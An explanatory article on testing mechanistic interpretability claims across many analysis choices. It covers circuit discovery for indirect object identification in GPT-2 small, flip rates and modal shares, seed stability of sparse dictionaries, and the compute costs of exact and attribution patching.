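# Checking interpretability claims across many analysis choices: compute cost and sampling

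## Interpretability claims and the choices behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour and what information passes between them. Its findings are usually claims about named components of one model. A well-known example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

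Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. On their account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name into the answer. Four other groups of heads play supporting roles or, in one case, push against the right answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the name movers, and the heads that suppress the wrong name, as background for a new study of the same task in the same model.

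To get from a trained network to that claim, Wang and colleagues had to make several choices that another competent team might have made differently.

| Choice | What Wang and colleagues did | What another team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Parts under study | Attention heads only | Include the other layers, or study connections between parts |
| How to switch a head off | Replace its output with an average | Replace its output with zero |
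| Comparison sentence | The same template with three unrelated names | The same two names with their roles swapped |
| Measure of success | Score of the right name minus score of the wrong one | Probability of the right name |
| Cut-off for counting a head | Heads with conspicuous effects; for one group, the top eight | A fixed numerical threshold |
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects | Other templates |

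Even those choices that look minor can change the result a lot, as the measure of success shows. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, using its own prompts and apparently a stricter rule, that the right name must be the model's actual next word.

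### Patching, circuits, dictionaries and probes

Most of the evidence for claims like this one comes from *activation patching*. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs while the model processes a text. The analyst runs the model on one sentence, overwrites a single activation with the value it took on another sentence, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the component carried information the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes to separate its direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. In this first step, patching three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers sharply lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one, while patching two other heads raised it.

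Every patching experiment requires four choices. The *ablation operator* determines whether the original activation is replaced with zero, an average, or the value from one particular other sentence. The *corrupted input* is that other sentence, which differs from the original in the information under study. The *metric* turns the model's output into a number. Wang and colleagues mostly used the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The *threshold* is how large an effect must be for a component to count. To save time, analysts often use *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching and scores all components at once instead of patching each in turn. It multiplies the change in each activation by the metric's sensitivity to that activation, so it is accurate where the metric responds roughly linearly and can be inaccurate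 elsewhere.

A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections that an analyst considers responsible for a behaviour. The usual test is to switch off everything outside it. When Wang and colleagues switched off every attention head except their 26, the model retained 87% of its full logit difference. When they switched off all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive took over the copying. So whether a head looks important depends partly on which other heads the analyst chooses to switch off at the same time.

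Other methods start from the activations rather than the components. A *sparse dictionary* is a trained set of directions used to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features, in the hope that each feature will match a single idea, such as "this name has occurred before". The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress activations into such features and reconstruct them. Researchers choose its width (how many features it holds), its sparsity (how few may be active at once), the random seed that sets its starting point, and the text used to produce its training data. A wider dictionary may split one feature of a narrower dictionary into several, so a claim about "the feature for repeated names" would refer to different things in the two.

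A *probe* is a small classifier that an analyst trains to read a property off the activations, such as whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. The analyst picks the layer to read from, the regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier simple) and the labels that define the property. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer but not that the model uses it, which is one reason why probing and patching can give different results for the same layer.

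### From single choices to a multiverse

An *axis* is an analysis choice with several defensible options, such as the metric. A *level* is one of those options, such as the logit difference. A *specification* is a complete analysis, with one level fixed on every axis. The *multiverse*, or full grid, is the set of all defensible specifications for one claim.

The number of specifications in a grid is the product of the number of options for each choice. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method for several disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) give the example of a study with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two ways to estimate them. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications, of which a conventional paper reports one. A patching study with three ablation operators, two corrupted inputs, three metrics and two thresholds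 also has 36, and running each with five random seeds raises the total to 180. Short and colleagues warn that researchers may have to exclude some combinations, because two sound options can be unsound together.

For the claim about GPT-2 small, the count reaches the thousands. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) built a grid of analysis choices for circuit discovery on this task, taking every option from a published implementation. Five of the seven ablation operators can each use any of four corrupted inputs, and the other two use none, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With seven discovery objectives (the quantity by which the search ranks connections), two prompt variants and five seeds, the plan had 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 *discovery cells*, each a single run of circuit discovery. Each cell yields twelve specifications, because an analyst can apply four metrics and three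 thresholds to the same run. This made 18,480 planned specifications for one behaviour of one small model, of which Mahale ran 15,840.

The method comes from psychology. Economists had long reported their regressions under a handful of alternative choices, but Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running the analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. They named this multiverse analysis and tested it on a published finding that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship. For the first of the two original studies, they found 120 consistent ways to prepare the data, seven of which gave a statistically significant result.

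Steegen and colleagues expected most multiverses to be smaller than theirs. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that researchers have since built them with thousands and even billions of models. The three, including Gelman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Steegen, treat the original idea mainly as a tool for criticising a finding and are more doubtful about using it to settle what is true.

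### Reading the results

The most common way to display thousands of results is the *specification curve*, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced in *Specification Curve*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020. The upper panel plots the estimate from each specification, sorted from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, marks in the lower panel show which level was active on each axis. A flat curve means that the choices hardly matter. Where the curve bends, the reader can check which marks cluster below it.

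Their worked example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They counted 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 supported the finding at the usual level of significance. The lower panel showed that a negative estimate required a combination of several particular choices, including leaving out the year and taking the logarithm of the damage in dollars.

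Claims about circuits are usually categories rather than numbers, so Mahale adapted the plot. The upper panel becomes a staircase with one step for each distinct claim, and the width of each step shows the fraction of specifications that lead to that claim. This requires a fixed rule for turning each circuit into a claim, such as naming the part of the network that contains most of the circuit.

Two numbers summarise such a staircase. Suppose an analyst runs ten specifications. Seven place a behaviour mainly in the late layers, two in the early layers and one in the middle. The *modal share* is the fraction of specifications that yield the most common claim, here 7/10 or 0.70. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, yield different claims. Ten specifications form 45 pairs. The seven that agree on "late" form 21 pairs among themselves and the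 two that agree on "early" form one, so 22 pairs agree and 23 do not, and the flip rate is 23/45, or 0.51. In general, if N is the number of specifications and n the number behind a given claim,

flip rate = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all claims] ÷ [N(N − 1)].

A flip rate of 0.51 means that two analysts who independently chose different specifications would disagree about half the time, even though a modal share of 0.70 sounds fairly reassuring. The flip rate also depends on how finely the claims are worded. If "early" and "middle" merge into "not late", the modal share stays at 0.70 but the flip rate drops to 21/45, or 0.47, though the circuits haven't changed. The number of possible claims, k, also limits the flip rate, which cannot rise much above 1 − 1/k when the grid is large. A flip rate of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum for a claim with two possible values, but well below the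 maximum of about 0.9 for a claim with ten.

Neither number is the probability that a claim is true. Short and colleagues insist that a result is not more likely to be correct just because it turns up often in a multiverse. Ten specifications that differ only in trivial ways will agree whether or not they are right, and an analyst can raise the modal share by adding more of them.

### Defensible is not the same as equivalent

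The opposite problem can arise when a grid mixes analyses that address different questions. A specification is *defensible* if a competent reviewer would accept it as the only analysis reported. Specifications are *equivalent* if one can expect them to answer the same question about equally well. Short and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from psychology. The share of correct responses and a sensitivity score that corrects for guessing habits are both standard measures of task performance, but they measure different things.

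In interpretability, too, the choice of ablation operator determines what is being tested. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which tests what the model does without the head altogether. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences, which tests what the model does without the information that varies across that set. If a head added the same constant to every sentence and later layers relied on that constant, the head would correctly be found important under zero ablation and idle under mean ablation. Wang and colleagues chose the mean because zero is an arbitrary value and gave them noisy results, but their choice of reference set also mattered. In ordinary sentences for this task, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them preserves the fact of repetition, which some of the heads detect. Averaging over sentences with three different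 names removes that information.

If a claim holds under one of these operators and fails under the other, the analyst has learned something about the head, and it would be a mistake to count the disagreement as fragility. Two random draws of names for the same templates, however, are about as close to equivalent as two levels can be, so a claim that changed between them would be seriously in doubt. The same confusion has arisen in social science. Rohrer and colleagues recount how Auspurg re-examined a large multiverse whose results varied widely. Once Auspurg had pinned down the exact quantity in question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the spread. Analysts can remove non-equivalent options from a grid before running it, but this takes expert labour.

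Even after pruning, there may be too many specifications to run. Running them all gives the exact modal share and flip rate for the chosen grid, but each new axis multiplies the number of runs. An analyst without enough compute can test a sample of the combinations, drawn at random or chosen in light of earlier results, perhaps with the help of a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the results of untested specifications from those already run. Or the analyst can vary the few axes that seem to matter most and hold the rest fixed. Both approaches leave part of the multiverse untested, and how much that matters depends on where the exceptions lie. Wang and colleagues faced a small version of this problem, with sets of heads in place of specifications. They wanted to know whether removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model would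 have similar effects, but there were far too many sets to try. Neither removing random sets nor removing whole groups of heads revealed a large discrepancy. A search that built up sets one head at a time, always looking for the worst case, found discrepancies as large as 87% of the model's original logit difference.

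## What rerunning an analysis under other choices protects against

Suppose a team reports that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects mainly in its late layers, but would have reported "early layers" if it had chosen another, equally respectable metric. Nobody could tell this from the one published analysis, but someone who reruns it under other choices might find out. The *protection* that a check offers is the probability that it reveals, before other people rely on a claim, that the claim depends on an arbitrary choice. A single analysis offers no protection. Running two specifications drawn at random offers protection equal to the flip rate, and running a full grid reveals every disagreement among the specifications in it.

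A claim can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to arbitrary choices. Analysts test a limited number of prompts, and another batch from the same source might have given a different answer under the same settings. Testing more prompts reduces this sampling noise, and repeated draws show how much the answer varies. The specifications may also all share an error, such as a mislabelled data set. Rerunning the analysis a thousand ways on the same bad labels may produce perfect agreement, and readers may then trust the claim more.

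In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) distinguish *variance*, the effect of a new data sample, from *robustness*, which concerns the effect of new settings. More data reduces variance but doesn't remove the effect of an arbitrary choice, since two analysts with unlimited prompts can still find different circuits if they use different ablation operators. Several explanations may also fit a model equally well even with unlimited data, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard warn that circuits that change from run to run don't prove non-identifiability, because some of the change may come from small samples and rough approximations.

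### A full grid for one behaviour

Mahale's grid for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small shows how much results can depend on analysis choices. One of its seven axes is the seed, which selects the prompts in this study. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same system would file compatible claims. A fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a claim about which band of layers dominates the circuit and whether its size is sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 specifications Mahale ran, 7,561 yielded a claim. In the rest, no circuit satisfied the threshold rule. The claims fell into nine classes, shown here as percentages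 of the 7,561.

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3 | 0.5 | 41.1 | 47.9 |
| Middle | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Late | 28.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 43.6 |

The flip rate was 0.73, where the maximum for nine classes is about 0.89, and the modal share was 41%. Mahale had decided beforehand to count a flip rate above 0.20 as instability, and to consider a claim fit to file only if its modal share reached 80% under the most lenient standard. A much simpler statement for a person affected by a decision, with only two possible values, was also below that threshold, with a modal share of 73%.

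The two most common claims place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the network. Mahale calls them contradictory, but they may be compatible. In the table, small circuits mostly lie late and large ones mostly early, so the model could have a few strong connections near the output and many weaker ones near the input, with each analyst seeing one part. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because 27% of pairs of specifications with circuits of the same size still differed on the layers.

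The circuits themselves had little in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair overlapped by 4%, and only one pair in a hundred overlapped by more than 80%. On average, though, the circuits overlapped far more than chance would predict. Two random circuits of 200 connections, the median size, would overlap by about 0.3%, and the average overlap in the grid was about 45 times that.

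Mahale also built 1,000 artificial multiverses from random circuits with the same sizes as the discovered ones. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones had a flip rate of 0.27 and the random ones 0.42, so the discovered circuits carry some information about the model, though too little to settle where the behaviour is located. Across all sizes, the random circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 0.68, but this comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and can produce only one claim.

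This is a preprint by a single author about one task in one small model. The confidence interval for the flip rate, 0.725 to 0.738, is narrow only because the grid is large, and it doesn't indicate the flip rate in other models. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, with 924 discovery cells, but the August 2026 preprint contains no results from it. The grid also covers only automated searches, so it doesn't show how often teams that traced a circuit by hand, as Wang and colleagues did, would disagree.

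### Changing the prompts and changing the settings

A grid that includes seeds mixes sampling noise with the effects of analysis choices. Méloux and colleagues measured the two separately, mostly with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores connections and averages the gradient over several steps between the original and corrupted inputs. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt.

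To measure the noise, they used the *bootstrap*, drawing 100 new data sets with replacement from the original and repeating the whole search on each. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared about 72. The overlap was 0.79 for newly generated data sets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase the agreement task, so the averages cover slightly different material. The researchers suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and stress that the number is tentative.

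A claim can hold even when many individual connections change, provided it is about broad bands of layers and doesn't name particular connections. In Mahale's grid, fixing the seed, and therefore the sample of prompts, lowered the flip rate by less than 0.001.

Some changes of settings on fixed data had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and measured how much each circuit overlapped with the median circuit for the task. The lowest overlaps were 0.07 for indirect objects and 0.09 for years. These circuits are tiny. In the first case, a circuit of nine connections shared one with a circuit of six. In the second, a circuit of ten connections shared three with a circuit of 28, and the overlap would have been only 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

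The circuits for indirect objects were also poor. Each of the seven differed from the full model's answer on at least 69% of inputs, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the stability of a good circuit. The year task provides better evidence, because six of its seven configurations had nearly the same error rate, about 20%, yet their overlaps with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. An analyst who judged circuits by that error rate would have had no reason to prefer any of the six. On subject-verb agreement, the overlaps were much higher, all at least 0.53.

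Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined which kinds of variation analysts can remove. They changed how EAP-IG scores connections, weighting each gradient by how far the activation actually moves at that step. Then they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with the new scores overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Part of the variation between samples therefore comes from how EAP-IG scores connections.

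Rewording the prompts, by contrast, did change the circuits. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences, which were written to several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no overlap between groups. Circuits depended on the template in a similar way in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160m. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Their paper says that this "may be challenging", while the abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* on the ICML website calls it impossible. The experiments support the weaker wording, because they cover only a handful of templates for simple tasks.

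The result is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts. The most likely reason is that they averaged the scores over a whole data set before picking a circuit, which can hide differences between sentences. If so, a claim could hold across a grid's prompt variants even though the model handles individual sentences quite differently. Mahale's grid has only two prompt variants, so it offers little protection against this.

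Some apparent circuit failures are caused by the metric. To judge a circuit, researchers often divide its effect on the output by the full model's effect. Wu and colleagues found a sentence for which this score was about 20 times worse than if the circuit had done nothing, and adding connections to the circuit made it worse. The full model's own effect on such sentences is close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies a small difference between the circuit and the model. An analyst who found this sentence in a rerun might wrongly conclude that the circuit had failed.

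### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap between circuits matters less if the circuits do the same thing. Networks contain redundant routes. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads, for example, other heads took over. A search that removes connections one at a time has to keep one of several workable routes, and a trivial difference between prompts can determine which one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers therefore shouldn't treat different circuits as evidence of different mechanisms.

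The study used a copying task in which the model is given a series of unrelated words, then the first five again, and must supply the word that followed them. The words came from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. Three circuit searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, removes a connection whenever patching it leaves the model's output nearly unchanged.

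In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, and circuits from the same band by only 39%. Yet a circuit found with one draw of words worked almost exactly as well on another draw from the same band. Connections found in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the model's internal state at the final word with its state from a sentence in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the answer followed the new state in at least 94% of cases, about as often as when both sentences came from the same band. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found different circuits that transferred well.

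These tests were run on small models trained on a task with two rules, to check that they could detect a real difference. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should recall the answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, separate experiments confirmed that different components handled the two rules. In those six, the components the search found for one rule did not help with the other, so the method does find separate mechanisms when they exist.

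If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the flip rate of 0.73 would mainly measure which of many equivalent circuits the search happened to return. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts. They agreed in 60% of cases, but circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

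Two circuits that are each right on 72% of prompts, with unrelated errors, will agree on about 60% of prompts (0.72² + 0.28²). Kappa is zero at this chance level of agreement and one at perfect agreement. In the preprint, Mahale reports a kappa of 0.015 and concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

That conclusion may go too far. About four in five pairs of specifications have different seeds, and the seed selects the prompts. Mahale doesn't state whether all the circuits were tested on the same prompts. If they weren't, the test compared circuits' results on different sentences, and kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits. The circuits also varied in quality. The smallest were right on about half the prompts, and a circuit that can barely do the task is weak evidence of how the model does it. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, checked that every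 circuit in their four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

Their own agreement figures are no stronger as evidence. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, but circuits with the same average accuracies (0.88 to 0.96) would agree on about 79 to 92% even with unrelated errors. Their case depends on the transfer and overwriting experiments, which Mahale did not repeat.

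Most of those experiments changed only the words in the prompts, while Mahale also changed the metric, the ablation operator and the discovery objective. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared search methods, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC ones recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, against 79 to 99% for ACDC. The EAP-IG circuits needed up to five times as many connections to recover half the accuracy. With a difference this large, the two methods' circuits are not interchangeable, whatever mechanism the model uses.

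So the objection is convincing for small changes of wording on simple tasks, but unresolved for changes of method. How much it matters also depends on the claim. Even if a single mechanism underlies all of Mahale's circuits, the results across the grid show that the claim that the behaviour sits in the late layers depends on an arbitrary choice. A claim that the model copies a name from earlier in the sentence, without specifying which layers do so, could still hold despite most of the same disagreements.

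### Dictionaries and probes

The simplest rerun for a sparse dictionary changes only the random seed. An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described training as robust across two seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries trained with different seeds feature by feature and found much less agreement.

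A feature has two directions, one that detects it in the activations and one that writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160m shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

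Many of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description scored highly on an automated test. The nearest feature in a second dictionary, however, responded to fragments of longer words. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. Overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older design, which limits activity with a penalty during training, gave more stable features than the popular TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations.

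Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. The average was about 75%, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Paulo and Belrose reported much lower figures, but they used other models, mostly wider dictionaries and a stricter test that compared both directions of each feature.

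The protection another seed provides depends on how often a feature reappears across runs. If a claim concerns a feature that reappears in 75% of runs, one new dictionary has a 25% chance of lacking that feature and so revealing that the claim depends on the seed. The chance is at least 95% for features that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable, which reappear in at most 5% of runs.

The unstable features also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were less active, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features more often responded to pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, though each dictionary divided that region into different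 features. A claim about the region could therefore hold under a new seed even if a claim about any single feature in it failed. Circuits are similar in that their individual connections change but their function may stay the same.

None of these studies reran a probe. Training one requires choices, and an analyst who then removes the property from the activations must also choose a removal method. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, discuss earlier work by Canby and colleagues, who treated removing a concept completely and leaving everything else intact as competing goals. Two analysts whose methods balance these goals differently could reach different conclusions from the same probe.

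### What a full grid cannot catch

A grid contains only the options that someone put into it. Mahale's grid, for instance, omits optimal ablation, a published method for replacing activations, because the software library behind the grid lacks it. The grid also omits ACDC, because all of the searches came from the attribution patching family. Adding missing options could raise or lower the flip rate, and there is no way to tell which from the grid alone. Mahale's inference that the measured flip rate is a lower bound for the full range of defensible choices therefore does not follow. In the earlier example of ten specifications with a flip rate of 0.51, adding five more that all give the most common claim, "late", would lower the flip rate to 0.36.

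Errors in the shared data are harder to notice. Bayat Makou and colleagues built their agreement task from pairs of singular and plural nouns that an automatic classifier had approved. A later audit showed that three pairs should not have passed, and two of them were already in the prompts. The effect was small, and the main exception to their finding remained when they left those pairs out of the evaluation. But because every circuit had come from the same pool of nouns, changing the metric or threshold would never have revealed the mistake.

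Measurement conventions can mislead in the same way. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that keeps only the selected connections. For the part of the circuit common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. If every specification in a grid used the looser test, circuits could appear faithful throughout, even if the grid varied every other choice.

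All the specifications in a grid can also share a deeper assumption. Lin and Liu argue that a successful intervention alone does not identify a mechanism. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the intervention doesn't activate a pathway the model would not normally use. They describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the supposedly correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Changing the metric or the threshold does not remove such an illusion, because every specification still relies on patching.

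Lin and Liu looked at ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found none, but they worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would hardly appear. The ten papers were hand-picked, so the audit can't show how common the omission is. It suggests, though, that someone who builds a grid from published methods may inherit unstated assumptions.

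Specifications in a grid can also agree because they are almost the same analysis. Mahale avoided some exact duplicates by not varying the corrupted input for the two ablation operators that ignore it. The 7,561 specifications that produced a claim still contained only 3,218 distinct circuits, because several thresholds or metrics often selected the same circuit.

The most common claim in Mahale's grid is that a large circuit lies mainly in the early layers. Of the 3,107 specifications that led to this claim, 2,692 had circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and every circuit of those sizes led to it. Random circuits of those sizes also produced only one claim each time, so the agreement among these 2,692 specifications is not evidence of a common discovery.

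## The compute cost of one more specification

Running a grid of 15,840 specifications usually takes far less than 15,840 times the compute of one analysis, because specifications share work. To check whether a circuit would survive a stricter threshold, an analyst can apply the new cut-off to the scores saved from the original search, which takes a fraction of a second. But a new set of prompts requires rerunning the analysis from the start.

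What matters is the *marginal cost* of a change, the extra compute it takes given what the analyst has already stored. Suppose an analysis has three stages, with a options at the start, b in the middle and c at the end, and that one run of each stage costs C₁, C₂ and C₃. The full grid then costs

total = a × C₁ + a × b × C₂ + a × b × c × C₃,

while running every specification from scratch would cost a × b × c × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃). A new option at the end adds only some short final runs. A new option at the start adds a run of everything that follows it.

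The grid that Mahale ran on GPT-2 small forms a tree:

```
10 prompt samples (2 prompt variants × 5 seeds)
└─ × 22 combinations of ablation operator and corrupted input = 220
   └─ × 6 discovery objectives = 1,320 discovery cells
      │  (score every connection)
      └─ × 4 metrics × 3 thresholds = 15,840 specifications
         (choose a circuit and turn it into a claim)
```

The plan had 1,540 cells, but one of the seven discovery objectives in the software crashed in all 220 of its cells, so the search ran 1,320 times. Each search supplied twelve specifications, so the crash removed 2,640 specifications from the grid.

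The last stage takes a little compute. The analyst uses the thresholds to choose among ten circuit sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections, and has to run the model at each size with only the candidate circuit intact. A metric that measures the damage from losing the circuit also requires runs with only the circuit switched off. Each cell therefore needs up to 20 test runs per prompt, but all twelve specifications can use the outputs. After that, Mahale's analysis needed no graphics processor (GPU). With the sufficiency metric, 78% of specifications yielded no circuit, so there were about four and a half specifications for each usable claim.

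### Counting passes through the model

Scoring the connections, called edges, takes more compute than any other stage of exact circuit discovery. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Each attention head has three inputs, which determine where it attends and what it copies, and each of these receives one edge from the text input and one from every component in earlier layers. Each layer has 13 components: 12 heads and one MLP, the block of ordinary neurons that follows them. The heads in layer b, counting from zero, therefore have 36 × (1 + 13b) incoming edges, which add up to 31,320 over the 12 layers. The MLPs receive another 1,014 and the output receives 157.

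To score one connection exactly, the analyst patches it alone and compares the output with that of a normal run. Méloux and colleagues give the cost as

forward passes = 2 × connections × inputs,

where a forward pass is one run of the model on one input. With 100 pairs of original and corrupted prompts, GPT-2 small needs 2 × 32,491 × 100, or about 6.5 million passes. Half of these are avoidable. The normal run is the same for every connection, so an analyst who stores it needs only about 3.2 million.

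Exact scores take much more compute in larger models, because each pass requires more arithmetic and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. By the same count, GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has about 2.2 million connections, 69 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each pass takes about 12 times the arithmetic. Exact scores would therefore take about 800 times as much compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares exact and approximate scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small but omits the exact ones for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) treats exact scoring as too compute-intensive even for GPT-2 small and tries it only on a four-layer model.

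Attribution patching needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass on the original. The backward pass computes the gradients and takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, repeats the gradient calculation at each step. If the last step is the original prompt, as in Hanna and colleagues' formula, the compute required for 100 prompt pairs is as follows.

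| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward-pass units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, repeating the normal run | 6,498,200 | 0 | 6.5 million |
| Exact, storing the normal run | 3,249,300 | 0 | 3.2 million |
| Attribution patching | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 600 | 500 | 1,600 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,100 | 3,000 | 9,100 |

The gap between exact patching and attribution patching widens as the model grows. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the number of passes grows with the number of inputs times the number of components for exact patching, but only with the number of inputs for attribution patching.

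Few steps seem to be enough. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 on three tasks, found that any number above two gave circuits of similar quality, and chose five to be safe. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses five, while *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses 30. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the midpoint of each step instead of the end, which makes the approximation error shrink with the square of the number of steps without extra compute.

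A slower variant interpolates the activations inside the model instead of the input. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, this requires a separate interpolation for each layer. With five steps, GPT-2 small would need at least 60 forward and backward passes per prompt pair instead of five. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, so the extra compute would add little beyond another option for this analysis choice.

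An analyst can use these figures to estimate the compute for a whole grid. If the analyst scored 100 prompt pairs with five steps in each of Mahale's 1,320 cells and then made 20 test runs per prompt, the total would be 1,320 × (1,600 + 2,000), or about 4.8 million units. Scoring a single cell exactly would take between 3.2 and 6.5 million units. Running all 15,840 specifications separately, with ten test runs per prompt for each, would take about 41 million units.

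Exact patching remains practical when a claim concerns whole components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so 100 prompt pairs need fewer than 16,000 passes. But an analyst may want to patch connections two at a time, because a backup component can hide the importance of the one it replaces. GPT-2 small has 528 million pairs of connections. Testing only the connections in a circuit reduces that number, but not always enough. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, projected that testing all pairs in the unmodified models would finish within a day in only 15 of 32 cases.

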